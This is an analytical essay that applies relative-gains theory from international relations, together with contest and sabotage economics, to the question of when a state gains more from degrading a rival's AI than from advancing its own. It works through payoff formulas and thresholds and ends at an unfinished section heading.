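# Relative and absolute gains in international relations, and when a state would rather degrade a rival's AI than advance its own

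## Relative gains, absolute gains and sabotage: the basic ideas

A state can judge a treaty, a policy or a technology by its absolute gains or its relative gains. An absolute gain is what the state itself gains, whatever others gain, and a relative gain is what it gains compared with a rival. Scholars of international relations have argued since the 1980s over which kind of gain governments care about, mostly with trade and alliances in mind. The argument also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). A government competing with another in AI can spend money on improving its own systems or on setting back its rival's, but setting back the rival's makes sense only if the rival's loss is worth something to it.

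In 1990 the American political economist Robert Reich asked audiences to choose between two outcomes. In the first, the United States economy grows by 25% and Japan's by 75%. In the second, the United States economy grows by 10% and Japan's by 10.3%. Americans are richer in the first case, but Japan gains a lot of ground on them. In the second, the relative size of the two economies barely changes. Someone who counts only absolute gains would choose the first. Anyone who picks the second is giving up more than half of the possible American growth to keep Japan from gaining much ground.

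Ordinary people do care about such gaps, up to a point. *Motivations for Choice* (Rousseau 2002) found that the concern varies with a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation, and that many people seek an equitable split instead. *Relative gains in the shadow of a trade war*, a survey experiment conducted during the trade war between China and the United States, found that people wanted their own country to gain more when both stood to gain. When the other country stood to lose, that preference no longer swayed their opinion. So wanting the bigger share of a joint gain is poor evidence of wanting the rival to become poorer. These were members of the public judging trade, and a defence ministry judging a military technology may feel differently.

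### Two reasons to refuse a good deal

In this literature, anarchy means that no authority above states can make them keep their promises, not that there is chaos. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, describes the result as a system of self-help, in which states turn to violence more readily because nobody can enforce a settlement.

Kenneth Waltz made anarchy the foundation of neorealism, a theory that explains the conduct of states by the structure of the international system rather than the character of their leaders. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), quoted in The Open University's course *China and the USA*, Waltz argues that even large gains for both sides will not lead two states to cooperate while each fears how the other will use its added strength. A trading partner may later become an enemy, and its economic growth can pay for an army. The course adds that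 realists also worry about dependence, because if one state needs the exchange much more than the other does, the other can threaten to cut it off. China and the United States have both long worried about their access to oil for this reason.

Robert Keohane replied to this pessimism in *After Hegemony* (1984), the central book of neoliberal institutionalism. He accepted much of the realists' starting point, including self-interested states and the lack of a world government, but argued that their conclusion did not follow. He saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. He and like-minded scholars reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. Repeated dealings change the incentives, because a player that cheats now can lose the other's cooperation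 later. International institutions help by setting common rules and making breaches easier to notice.

Inspectors and published accounts can reassure a government that expects to be cheated, but not one that expects its rival to keep the agreement and grow stronger from it. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this point against Keohane and his fellow neoliberals, arguing that they misread what realists believe anarchy does to states. His notes cite a concession by one of them, Arthur Stein, that Stein's own theory assumed actors who care only about their own returns. If that assumption is wrong, a theory could fully explain how to prevent cheating and still overestimate how much states will cooperate.

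### Grieco's payoff formula

Grieco wrote the realist view of a state's interests as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what the rival gains, and U is what the outcome is worth to the state. The weight on relative gains is k, so U falls by k for each unit by which the rival gains more than the state. When the state gains more than the rival, the bracket is negative and the gap raises U. Grieco thought that k varies from one relationship to another but, as Lieshout reports, never falls to zero, even between allies.

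Suppose a deal brings the state 3 and its rival 5. With k = 0, the state ignores the gap and values the deal at 3. With k = 1, it subtracts the gap of 2 once, which leaves 1, so it still accepts. With k = 2, it subtracts the gap twice, which leaves −1, so it rejects a deal that would have made it better off in absolute terms. It rejects the deal whenever k is above 1.5.

The same arithmetic applies to Reich's choice if we treat percentage points of growth as units of gain (a rough treatment, since the two economies differ in size). Fast growth is then worth 25 − 50k to the United States and slow growth 10 − 0.3k, so the slow option wins once k passes about 0.3. Even this fairly modest weight is enough to make someone give up 15 points of growth, because the gap in the fast option is so wide. Past k = 0.5 the fast option has negative value, so the person would rather see neither economy grow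 than choose it. An analyst who assigns a high k to a government should check whether he believes it has such preferences.

Lieshout found two faults in the formula that carry over to AI. One is that it does not match Grieco's own words. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to join, or will leave, an arrangement from which its partners gain more. But under the formula, a state with k = 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts even though its partner gains more than twice as much. The smaller k is, the more unequal the bargains a state will accept. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a government that cares about relative gains will refuse any deal that favours its rival, and a worse one to infer from such a refusal that it will attack.

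His other complaint concerns the baseline. A state may resent that an ally gains far more than it does from a pact against a common enemy, but sign anyway because the enemy would destroy it without the pact. The outcome should be compared with what would happen otherwise. For sabotage, this means comparing the world after the act with the world in which the state held back. That second world would seldom match the present, because both states' AI would have kept improving.

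Not everyone came to accept a k. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, denies that every sound model of a state needs a separate term for relative gains. But the debate had already shifted by then. Much of *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange between Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), is about when relative gains matter and how strongly. That question is more useful for judging a particular government.

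### What a rival's loss is worth

The formula was meant for deals, but it also puts a price on harm. Collecting the terms gives

U = (1 + k)V − kW

so each unit that the rival loses is worth k to the state, and each unit that the state gains is worth 1 + k.

| Weight on relative gains (k) | Worth of the deal (V = 3, W = 5) | Worth of one more unit for the state | Worth of one less unit for the rival |
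|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The first row shows why the old debate matters here. A state with k = 0, whose own gain does not depend on how the rival fares, gets nothing from the rival's failure, so it has no reason to spend resources on causing it. If it also benefits from the rival's progress, say through trade, it has a reason to prevent the failure.

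When k is above zero, a state will give up some of its own gains to reduce its rival's. At k = 1 it would give up as much as half a unit to make the rival lose one unit, and at k = 2 as much as two-thirds. This limit approaches a full unit as k grows but never reaches it. Under Grieco's formula, then, even a government obsessed with its rival will choose sabotage only if the rival loses more than the government does.

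### Contests, effort and sabotage

A party can have the same motive without any concern for relative gains. In economics, a contest is a situation in which parties spend unrecoverable resources to try to win a prize or a share of one. Examples include patent races, lobbying, competition for promotions and wars. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) surveys what happens when contestants can hurt each other as well as exert themselves. In its basic model, a contestant's expected payoff is the value of the losing prize, plus the chance of winning times the difference between the winning and losing prizes, minus the cost of everything the contestant does to improve that chance.

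A contestant can improve its chance of winning in two ways. It can spend resources to raise its own capability (own effort), or it can take a deliberate, costly action to lower its rival's (sabotage). Because the two contestants' chances of winning add up to one, lowering the rival's chance raises the saboteur's. Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and an act of sabotage that costs 3 raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The expected gain is 5, which exceeds the cost. Sabotage can therefore be worthwhile even for a contestant that cares only about its own payoff, which in Grieco's terms has a k of zero.

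That is why the condition in the previous passage, that the state's own gain does not depend on how the rival fares, is necessary. A government that wants only its own prosperity may still have a motive to damage a rival's AI, if part of what it hopes to get from AI goes only to whoever is ahead. If V already includes the loss from coming second, raising k for the same loss counts this motive twice and makes sabotage look more attractive than it is.

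In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from similar behaviour by its motive. People who punish are usually enforcing a norm or a sense of fairness, often with no material benefit in view, while people who are merely nasty enjoy the destruction. Saboteurs expect to profit. Punishment and sabotage are harder to tell apart when a powerful party bends a norm to suit itself. Burma's military rulers presented the detention of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi as punishment, but Chowdhury and Gürtler class it as sabotage of a political rival. Governments often describe measures against a competitor as penalties for bad behaviour, so a government's label is weak evidence of whether a measure is punishment or sabotage.

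The survey counts a wide range of acts as sabotage. In one of its examples, the owner of the National Cash Register Company sent out salesmen in the 1890s to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders. The survey also includes the theft of a competitor's secrets, which fits the definition awkwardly. A state that copies a rival's AI system and leaves the original untouched has raised its own capability without lowering the rival's, so an estimate of incentives should count the theft as own effort.

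Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey also classes withholding help as a mild form of sabotage. At Microsoft, where managers ranked engineers against one another, engineers kept information from colleagues to stop them from getting ahead. Drago and Garvey, whom Chowdhury and Gürtler cite, surveyed Australian employees and found that people help each other less when their pay depends on relative performance. Between states, withholding goods, knowledge or services that a rival needs, for example through export controls, is better called denial and kept separate from sabotage. Denial is lawful and open, so a state that practises it gives up sales and goodwill but does not have to hide what it is doing. A saboteur bears the burden of the act itself, of concealing it and of any punishment that follows discovery. Between armed states, the punishment can far outweigh the other two.

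Laboratory experiments and studies of sport confirm the theory's prediction that people sabotage rivals when relative performance decides the prize. Field evidence outside sport is scarce, because people rarely leave a record of their sabotage. Evidence about governments is bound to be even harder to find, since their secret operations may become public decades later or never. The theory gives good reason to expect that states have a motive for sabotage, but it is a much weaker basis for saying how often they act on it.

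### The question and the steps

Seven steps can help an analyst judge when a government would gain more from setting back a rival's AI than from advancing its own. The first is to find out why the state would care about the gap between its AI and the rival's. The analyst then compares the effect of a unit of sabotage with that of a unit of effort on the state's own AI, counts the rivals, and estimates how much a lead in AI is worth militarily and how much the rival's progress is worth to the state's own economy. The last two steps are to account for detection, retaliation and agreed restraint, and to check the estimate against what governments have done.

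## Find out why a state would care about the gap

A government may dislike a rival's progress in AI in itself, or it may worry only about what the rival could do with it. Either government might turn down a deal that favours the rival, so Grieco's formula would give both a positive k. But they would react differently to new circumstances. Better defences, for example, would reassure only the government that fears coercion. To predict whether a government will resort to sabotage, an analyst has to know why it cares about the gap as well as how much.

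The original debate does little to explain why a state would care about the gap. Halás, in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, complains that its participants never formalised k, and proposes a way to do so. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead assumed that states care only about their own gains and showed that they could still end up worrying about the gap.

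### When a surplus can turn into force

Most scholars traced the quarrel between realists and neoliberals to different assumptions about what states want. Powell kept those wants constant and varied the constraints that states face. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller notes that economists treat firms the same way. They assume that a monopolist and a firm with many competitors both maximise profit, and they attribute the monopolist's higher prices to its lack of competition.

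In Powell's game, two states interact over two periods, and each wants only the largest total for itself. If they cooperate in the first period, one may gain more than the other. The state that gained more may be able to use its surplus to attack in the second period, and the earlier gap would then cause the other state an absolute loss. Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker would lose by fighting.

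The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Powell's own payoffs. In the first period, a deal would bring the state 3 and its rival 5, while each would get 2 without it. In the second period, each side starts with assets worth 10, either side can attack, and the winner takes all 20. The odds are even if the two gained equally in the first period. Each unit of gap adds 10 percentage points to the chances of the side that gained more, so this deal would raise the rival's chance of victory to 70%.

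Suppose fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 6. After the deal, the rival could expect 70% of 20, or 14, from an attack, minus the 6 lost in fighting. That leaves 8, less than the 10 it already has, so it keeps the peace. The state ends up with 3 + 10 = 13 if it signs and 2 + 10 = 12 if it refuses, so it signs even though the rival gains more.

If fighting reduced each side's payoff by only 1, an attack would be worth 14 − 1 = 13 to the rival, so the rival would attack. The state could then expect 30% of 20, minus 1, which is 5, and its total from signing would be 3 + 5 = 8. Refusing would still give it 12, because neither side profits from attacking when the odds are even. The state would therefore reject a deal that it would sign if fighting reduced payoffs more, even though its preferences are the same in both cases.

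The rival is also worse off, with 12 instead of the 15 it would have had with the deal and peace. It would gladly promise not to attack, but the state has no reason to believe the promise, because the rival will gain from attacking as soon as the deal has made it stronger. Scholars call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to use that strength. If the two could split the deal's 8 units evenly, the temptation to attack would disappear and each would end up with 14. So when using force brings only small losses, unequal deals are ruled out, but cooperation is still possible. However, an even split requires both sides to know in advance how much each will gain, and with a technology as unpredictable as AI they may not.

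Keohane's remedy for cheating is the prospect of future dealings, but that does not solve this problem, because the loser of a war may not survive to take part in them. Miller observes that a game in which one side can eliminate the other is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Working out k from the cost of force

Each side in the example would lose 1 unit by fighting, leaving 18 of the 20, so both have a reason to settle. But the rival will not settle for less than the 13 it expects from attacking, which leaves the state at most 7 of its original 10. The state's total from the deal is then at most 10, less than the 12 it gets by refusing, so the threat of attack is enough to make the state refuse, even if no war occurs.

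The table repeats this calculation for other costs of fighting, assuming that the state gets the best settlement the rival would accept. Someone who knew nothing about the threat would need the k in the last column to reproduce the state's valuation of the deal with Grieco's formula.

| Cost of fighting to each side | What the state keeps in the second period | Its total with the deal (12 without) | The k that fits |
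|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 10 | 13 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, the state ends up 2 worse off with the deal than without it. Grieco's formula gives the same result when k is 1.5, because the deal is then worth 3 − 1.5 × 2 = 0 to the state, and refusing it is worth 2. An observer who saw the cost of fighting fall from 4 to 1 would think that the state had become obsessed with its rival.

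The example also suggests that a single k is too simple. When fighting costs 1, a gap of half a unit shifts the odds by only 5 percentage points. On a stake of 20, that shift is worth 1, which just covers the rival's cost of fighting, so the rival cannot exploit a gap of that size or smaller and the state is not harmed. The state loses 2 for every further unit of gap. It therefore gains from trimming its rival's lead only when that lead is more than half a unit.

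The state could also leave the rival's lead alone and raise the rival's cost of fighting. Raising it from 1 to 4, perhaps through better defences or a surer ability to retaliate, would remove the threat from a gap of 2. Sabotage would have to shrink the gap to half a unit to have the same effect. An analyst who compares sabotage only with the state's own work on AI will miss this alternative, which may be cheaper than either and is usually less provocative than an attack on the rival's systems. However, it doesn't help a government that dislikes being behind for its own sake.

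In his 1994 review essay, Powell accepts that Grieco's formula may serve as a reduced form, a shorthand that gives a fuller model's results without its workings, though he doubts that Grieco meant it that way. If k is a shorthand, it is reliable only while the circumstances behind it stay the same. A value of k that fitted a government's conduct in a calm decade may be badly wrong once a new weapon makes force easier to use.

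### A gap can matter when nobody attacks

Even if the threat of war between nuclear powers is too remote to give k much weight, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) gives a reason to care about the military balance in peacetime. In its model, two states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can use arms to deter attacks and take territory, but arms also influence how they resolve a set of disputed issues. Suppose the disputes are over fishing grounds and trade rules worth 10 a year, and two evenly armed states split them equally. If better weapons let the rival claim 6, the state loses 1 every year even without a war.

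Both states would be richer if they agreed to arm less. Fearon calls the limit on such agreements the "war constraint", meaning that each state must expect at least as much from peace as from war. If both have very few arms, one can build a winning force before the other reacts, and peace no longer meets this condition. The states can therefore cut their arms only so far. How far depends on their own choices, including how much they arm.

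Another invented example shows how the constraint works. Each state gets 5 a year from the disputed issues and spends 1 on arms, so peace is worth 4. A state that arms in secret and attacks has a 75% chance of winning. The winner gets all 10 a year and no longer needs an army, because it has no rival. War costs the equivalent of 3 a year, so the attack is worth 0.75 × 10 − 3 = 4.5. That is more than peace is worth, so peace at this level of arms will not last. Now suppose each state spends 2 on arms, and this lowers a surprise attack's chance of success to 55%. Peace is then worth 3 and an attack 2.5, so peace holds. Both states would rather spend only 1, and the extra spending is part of what Fearon means by the costs of anarchy.

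However, arming to deter also makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for the arms. When the state in the example spends 1, it prefers peace as long as its chance of winning a war is no more than 70%. When it spends 2, it prefers peace only if that chance is no more than 60%. In Fearon's model, this creates a feedback loop, because the state becomes harder to deter and its rival may need more arms of its own, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too.

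Anything that makes war more attractive compared with peace tightens the constraint. If war costs the equivalent of 2 a year instead of 3, an attack with a 55% chance of success is worth 3.5, and spending 2 each on arms is no longer enough to keep the peace. Richer spoils, an advantage for whoever strikes first, or a way to build up forces unnoticed would have the same effect. AI could plausibly contribute to several of these. For example, software is easier to hide than a tank division and much faster to copy.

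One part of the argument, Fearon's feedback loop, applies better to purely military AI than to commercial AI. Money spent on missiles buys nothing but security, so it makes peace less rewarding. Much of the money spent on AI pays for itself through ordinary commercial use. A race in commercial AI would therefore not reduce the value of peace as an arms race does, even if some of the technology later proved useful to armies.

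Fearon contrasts his argument with the usual account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In that account, the problem is uncertainty, because two states may both be satisfied with their borders but neither can be sure that the other is. In Fearon's model, states spend on arms even without this uncertainty. A government could therefore be certain that its rival does not want its territory and still have reason to worry about the rival's lead.

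A lead too small to exploit at once may still matter if more are likely to follow. In another model, Fearon has two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the division in one period sets the odds of victory in the next. One state makes a new division, and the other can accept it or go to war to reverse it. War eliminates one of them, so a small loss of land is rarely worth fighting over. But each concession weakens the state that makes it before the next demand, and its territory can shrink bit by bit. An analyst should be slow to dismiss a government's alarm over a minor lead if the rival gains another one every year.

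### Is force the only source of concern?

In a 1993 exchange, Grieco and colleagues debated whether Powell had captured the realist argument. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Reich's experiment illustrates his point. An American who preferred slow growth for both countries can hardly have feared that Japan, a military ally, would invade. He may have worried that American firms would lose markets or that Washington would lose influence, or he may just have disliked coming second.

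Powell's reply discussed what modellers gain from alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. He and Snidal, whose result on the number of states comes in a later step, both presented their work as building on elements of both realism and neoliberalism. That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, since modellers can isolate one source of concern without denying that others exist. But it does not help an analyst decide how much of a particular government's k comes from each source.

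Grieco's criticism supports the idea of a fixed k less than it may seem to. Lost markets and lost influence are consequences of a gap, just as a military threat is, so an analyst can ask how likely they are and what would prevent them. If a government fears that a rival with better AI will cut off its access to the technology, a second supplier should reduce its concern. The dislike of coming second is different because only catching up would remove it. Surveys find something like this dislike among the public, but that doesn't establish that a cabinet would risk a confrontation over it. Without direct evidence that a government would, it is safer to assume that most of its concern depends on circumstances.

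### Confusing assumptions with behaviour

Miller thinks the debate over absolute and relative gains was misconceived from the start. Drawing on Powell and on a 2007 book by R. Harrison Wagner, he argues that both camps mistook their assumptions about states for descriptions of what states do. If a government rejects a trade agreement, a realist can say it minded the other side's larger gain, and a neoliberal can say it expected the other side to cheat. The refusal is consistent with both explanations, so it cannot settle the debate. Miller also objects to explaining such behavior by anarchy, because anarchy is constant, while states are much more suspicious of some partners than of others.

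Wagner also argues, according to Miller, that all gains are relative when states are dividing something. Two people who split a dollar cannot both get a bigger share. Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which reaffirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. China kept what it held, and India accepted less than it wanted. Miller treats any goodwill that followed as a dividend of the agreement, not an absolute gain from the division.

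This goes too far as a description of AI, because its benefits are not a fixed sum. A medical discovery made with a rival's system can be useful to everybody. Still, the distinction between shares and dividends is helpful. Two states divide influence over a disputed border or technical standards between them, so a rival's setback can enlarge a state's share. Trade and research can pay dividends to both, and a state that damages its rival's AI may lose some of them.

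Miller's complaint about untestable assumptions is also less convincing against Powell's version of the argument. If a government's concern for relative gains comes from a threat, it should fall when force becomes more costly and rise when force becomes less costly, whereas a fixed taste should stay the same. An analyst can check this by comparing how a government treated the same rival before and after the military situation changed, though the check is imperfect because other things, such as the people in office, will have changed too. Miller draws a compatible lesson from Powell's 1994 essay, that a state's degree of concern for relative gains is something to explain.

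### What to ask about a particular government

An analyst can start by asking whether the rival could use its lead to coerce the state, which means identifying something the AI system would let the rival threaten to do or withhold. Such a threat is fairly easy to identify for a system that finds weaknesses in military networks, and hard to identify for one that recommends films. Because the answer will often differ between capabilities, a single k for "AI" is likely to be an average of largely unrelated values.

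The path must also lead to something the rival does not already have. Powell (1996) sets out the argument that a state is unlikely to gain more than it loses by using force when the existing division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power. A rival with a 70% chance of winning a war has little to fight for if it already holds 70% of what is in dispute, but it has a motive to demand more if it holds only half. By this reasoning, a recent lead is more dangerous than an old one of the same size, because the rival has not yet used it to improve its position.

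A lead in technology can disappear, so it matters how soon the rival could use it. In the example where fighting costs 1, a state that signs the deal gains 1 extra unit in the first period and loses 3 in the second if the rival's advantage lasts that long. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it will last, the expected loss is 0.75 and the state should sign. It should refuse only if the chance is greater than one in three. A government that expects to catch up within a year has much less to fear from a lead that would take five years to become a usable weapon. A very rapid shift in power is harder to wait out, and is covered in the step on military value.

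The losses that matter here are those the rival's leaders expect their own state to suffer if it uses coercion. They include damage from war and retaliation, and the trade and allies the rival would forfeit by making threats. Between states with secure nuclear forces, these losses would be enormous, which may keep k for outright attack close to zero when the lead in AI is ordinary. The prospect of such losses does much less to prevent pressure over smaller disputes, where neither side expects the other to risk a nuclear war. An analyst who rules out war therefore still has to consider what the rival could demand short of it.

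The most common error at this step is to treat a government's hostility as a fixed preference. An official calls the rival's progress intolerable, and the analyst writes down a high k and leaves it in the estimate for years. Powell's distinction between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions is useful here, although he warns against pushing it too hard. What one game treats as an outcome may be only a policy choice in a larger game. A government may seem to want a weaker rival for its own sake when it really wants to be safe, and it may stop trying to weaken the rival if it finds a better way to do that.

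The error can also work in the other direction. A government that has traded happily with its rival for twenty years may appear to have a k of zero. If a new system then gives the rival a cheap way to disable its defences, its past behaviour is a poor guide to what the government will do next. The analyst should re-estimate k whenever the threat changes, even if the ministers and their speeches have not.

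## Compare a unit of sabotage with a unit of own effort

An analyst who knows how much a government cares about the gap, and why, can ask whether its next unit of resources would do it more good if spent on its own AI or on sabotage. A unit can be any fixed amount, such as a billion dollars or a year's work by a thousand engineers, as long as it is the same for both. A unit of own effort raises the state's capability by e, and a unit of sabotage lowers the rival's by s. If e is 2 points and s is 3, the ratio s/e is 1.5. Whether that is high enough to favor sabotage depends on how much the government values each change, so the analyst needs to find the threshold value of s/e above which sabotage is the better use of the next unit.

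### The threshold under Grieco's formula

The derivation here is an illustration that builds on Grieco's formula, not a result of his. Assume that each unit of capability brings its owner one unit of gain. Since the state's own gain is worth 1 + k a unit and the rival's loss is worth k, a unit of own effort adds (1 + k)e to U and a unit of sabotage adds ks. Sabotage adds more when

s/e > (1 + k)/k

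The threshold for s/e is 3 at k = 0.5, 2 at k = 1 and 1.25 at k = 4. If s/e is 1.5, a government with k = 4 would choose sabotage and one with k = 1 would not.

The threshold stays above 1 however high k is, because adding a unit to the state's own capability narrows the gap as much as removing a unit from the rival's, and the added capability is also useful in itself. Concern for the gap is therefore never enough on its own to justify sabotage.

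The k in this formula should be the one that applies to the next unit. In the earlier example where each side loses 1 by fighting, the state lost nothing from a gap of up to half a unit and lost 2 for every further unit. With a gap of 2, the relevant k is 2 and the threshold is 1.5. Once the gap is down to half a unit, k is zero and no value of s/e would justify more sabotage. The k of 1.5 that fitted the deal as a whole would give a threshold of 1.67 throughout, which is slightly too high while the gap is above half a unit and far too low after that.

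### When part of the value goes to whoever is ahead

A government that cares only about its own gains needs a different calculation, because its motive for sabotage comes from the prize and not from k. Let x be the state's capability and y the rival's, and let

U = a·x + B·x/(x + y)

The own-use value, a, is what each unit of capability is worth to the state, regardless of how much the rival has, for example through better medicine or cheaper software. The positional prize, B, is the part of the technology's value that depends only on the state's standing relative to the rival. The fraction x/(x + y) is the state's share of that prize, or its chance of winning all of it. This formula is also an illustration, though economists often use the same fraction to model contests.

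Differentiating the formula gives the value of a small change. One more unit of x is worth a + By/(x + y)², and one unit off y is worth Bx/(x + y)². If both capabilities are 1, these come to a + B/4 and B/4. Sabotage is then the better use of the next unit when

s/e > 1 + 4a/B

The table applies this with a = 1. Its last column shows the k that would give the same threshold under Grieco's formula.

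| Positional prize (B) | Worth of one more unit for the state | Worth of one less unit for the rival | Threshold for s/e | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 | 10 |

When AI is mostly a useful tool, as in the first row, sabotage would have to be eleven times as effective as own effort to be the better choice. When nearly all of AI's value goes to the leader, sabotage only has to be slightly more effective. The equivalent k is B/4a, so a government with no interest in relative gains can behave exactly as if it had a k of 1 or 10. Including the same prize in both B and k would count it twice.

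A bigger prize makes both effort and sabotage more attractive. When B rises from 4 to 40, the value of the state's own next unit rises from 2 to 11, and the value of the rival's loss rises from 1 to 10. In experiments reported in *Sabotaging competitors, both real and illusory*, Engel and Simon (2025) compared four levels of competition and found that more intense competition generally increased both people's effort on a task and their tendency to sabotage their counterpart. Chowdhury and Gürtler report similar evidence from Spanish football, where teams responded to a larger reward for winning by fielding more attackers and more defenders. Counting defenders as saboteurs is a stretch, but fouls also increased. So a surge in a government's spending on its own AI doesn't show that it has lost interest in sabotage, since a larger prize would encourage both.

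The own-use value is as hard to estimate as the prize. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's limited capacity to check what AI systems produce will cap the value an economy gets from them, however capable the systems are. If they are right, the next unit of capability could be worth much less than the average one. Halving a from 1 to 0.5, with B at 4, lowers the threshold from 2 to 1.5. The prediction comes from a theoretical model, and the same bottleneck might also reduce the positional prize, because armies have to check their systems too. A government could instead spend the money on training more people to check AI output, which would get more value from the capability it already had and raise the threshold again.

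### What a lead does to the threshold

When the two capabilities differ, the threshold becomes

s/e > y/x + a(x + y)²/(Bx)

If a is zero, capability is useful only for winning the prize, and the threshold reduces to y/x. A state twice as capable as its rival then has a threshold of 0.5, so it should choose sabotage if a unit of sabotage takes more than half as much capability from the rival as a unit of its own effort would add at home. The weaker state's threshold is 2.

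The leader has the lower threshold because a share depends on the ratio of the two capabilities, so a 1% loss to the rival changes the share as much as a 1% gain by the state. If the state has a capability of 2 and the rival has 1, a 1% gain adds 0.02 units to the state and a 1% loss removes 0.01 from the rival. The leader can therefore get the same improvement in its share by removing half as much capability as it would need to add, while the laggard would have to remove twice as much.

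Own-use value weakens this result. With a = 1 and B = 4, the threshold is 1.63 for the state that is twice as capable and 4.25 for the one that is half as capable. The leader is still more likely to choose sabotage, but now only when sabotage is more effective than own effort. Its incentive to sabotage also weakens if its lead keeps growing. At ten times the rival's capability, its threshold rises to 3.13 because it already holds most of the prize and has little left to gain.

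Evidence from sport points the other way. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in judo world championships, lower-ranked fighters made more use of illegal moves intended to hinder an attack, and higher-ranked fighters were more often the targets. They also cite Deutscher and colleagues, who explain that this can happen even in a two-player contest because weaker players gain less from productive effort, so they put less into it and use sabotage instead. Data from German professional football fitted this explanation.

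The two findings are compatible, because the formula gives only the threshold and the explanation from sport concerns e. Suppose a is zero and a unit of sabotage by either side takes 1 from its rival. If a unit of own effort adds 2.5 for the leader and only 0.4 for the laggard, the leader's ratio is 0.4, below its threshold of 0.5, and the laggard's is 2.5, above its threshold of 2. Only the laggard would then sabotage. A country behind in AI may have a low e because it lacks chips and experienced researchers, but it can also copy methods that the leader discovered at great expense, which would raise its e. An analyst has to work out which of these matters more before saying which side is more likely to sabotage.

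The comparison also depends on the kind of damage. Destroying a stock of equipment takes a fixed amount from a rival of any size, while slowing all its projects by a tenth takes more from a larger rival. Liu, Lu and colleagues analyse the proportional kind in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*. In a proportional version of the illustration, s becomes the percentage that a unit of sabotage takes off the rival's capability, and e becomes the percentage that a unit of own effort adds to the state's. The table compares the thresholds for a prize of 4, with capabilities of 2 and 1 where one side leads and 1 and 1 where they are level.

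| How s and e are measured | Own-use value (a) | State twice as capable | Equal | State half as capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Units | 1 | 1.63 | 2 | 4.25 |
| Percentages | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentages | 1 | 3.25 | 2 | 2.13 |

If effort is measured by the percentage change it produces, the leader loses its advantage as a saboteur when a is 0 and is at a disadvantage when a is 1. A 1% improvement to a large AI sector is worth more in everyday use than a 1% improvement to a small one, so the leader gives up more by choosing sabotage. Any claim that leaders or laggards are more inclined to sabotage should therefore specify what a unit of effort achieves.

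### Which results depend on the formula

Chowdhury and Gürtler's basic model has no term for own-use value. A contestant's performance matters only because it helps them win. That suits an employee competing for a promotion, since the extra sales belong to the firm whether or not the employee gets the job. But a state can still use its own AI even if it comes second. Applying the basic model to governments unchanged would therefore set a to zero and make sabotage look better than it is.

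In their model, each contestant's cost depends on how much effort and sabotage it chooses, and the contestant increases its sabotage until the gain from a little more equals the added cost. The thresholds above instead compare equal amounts of resources, so they leave out the costs of concealment and punishment, which belong in the step on detection and retaliation.

Other results depend on how capability affects the chance of winning. Suppose the prize goes to whoever performs best, and each side's performance is its capability plus some luck. Then only the difference between the two capabilities matters, so reducing the rival's capability by one unit is worth as much to the state as raising its own by one unit. With a = 0, the threshold is 1 whatever the lead, and the contrast between 0.5 and 2 disappears.

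Contests also differ in how strongly they reward a small advantage. Raising both capabilities to a power r makes the share xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), which is more sensitive to a gap when r is above 1. The threshold for equals becomes 1 + 4a/(rB), so with a = 1 and B = 4 it falls from 2 at r = 1 to 1.25 at r = 4. *Sabotage* (2024), a chapter in a textbook on contests, likewise warns that contests highly responsive to effort may create a significant incentive to sabotage. But when a = 0, r changes the value of both activities in the same proportion, so it does not affect the thresholds of 0.5 and 2.

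All of these versions assume that sabotage doesn't change the size of the prize. Chowdhury and Gürtler point to an exception, a model by Beviá and Corchón in which contestants share what they jointly produce, so a saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total. In the extreme case, the prize is proportional to x + y and the state's share is x/(x + y). The state then receives an amount proportional to x alone, so it gains nothing from the rival's loss. Part of the market for AI services may work like this, if damage to one supplier makes customers wary of the technology in general. Sabotage doesn't shrink influence over a disputed border in the same way.

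Contestants may also have some choice over what they compete for. Chung's *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* models two unequal contestants who first choose the prize they will receive if they win, where a higher target raises the cost of their productive effort. Neither sabotages the other in any equilibrium. Governments choose their prizes less freely, and the model's link between targets and costs is special. Still, the result is a reason not to treat B as fixed when two governments could aim at different uses of AI.

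If the two sides are equally capable, the contest treats them alike and the prize is fixed, then removing one unit of the rival's capability raises the state's share as much as adding one unit of its own. This holds under other formulas too. If the state's own capability also has any value outside the contest, the threshold rises above 1. Between close competitors, sabotage is therefore the better choice only if it removes more than one unit from the rival for the same effort that would add one unit to the state's own capability.

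### When the rival responds

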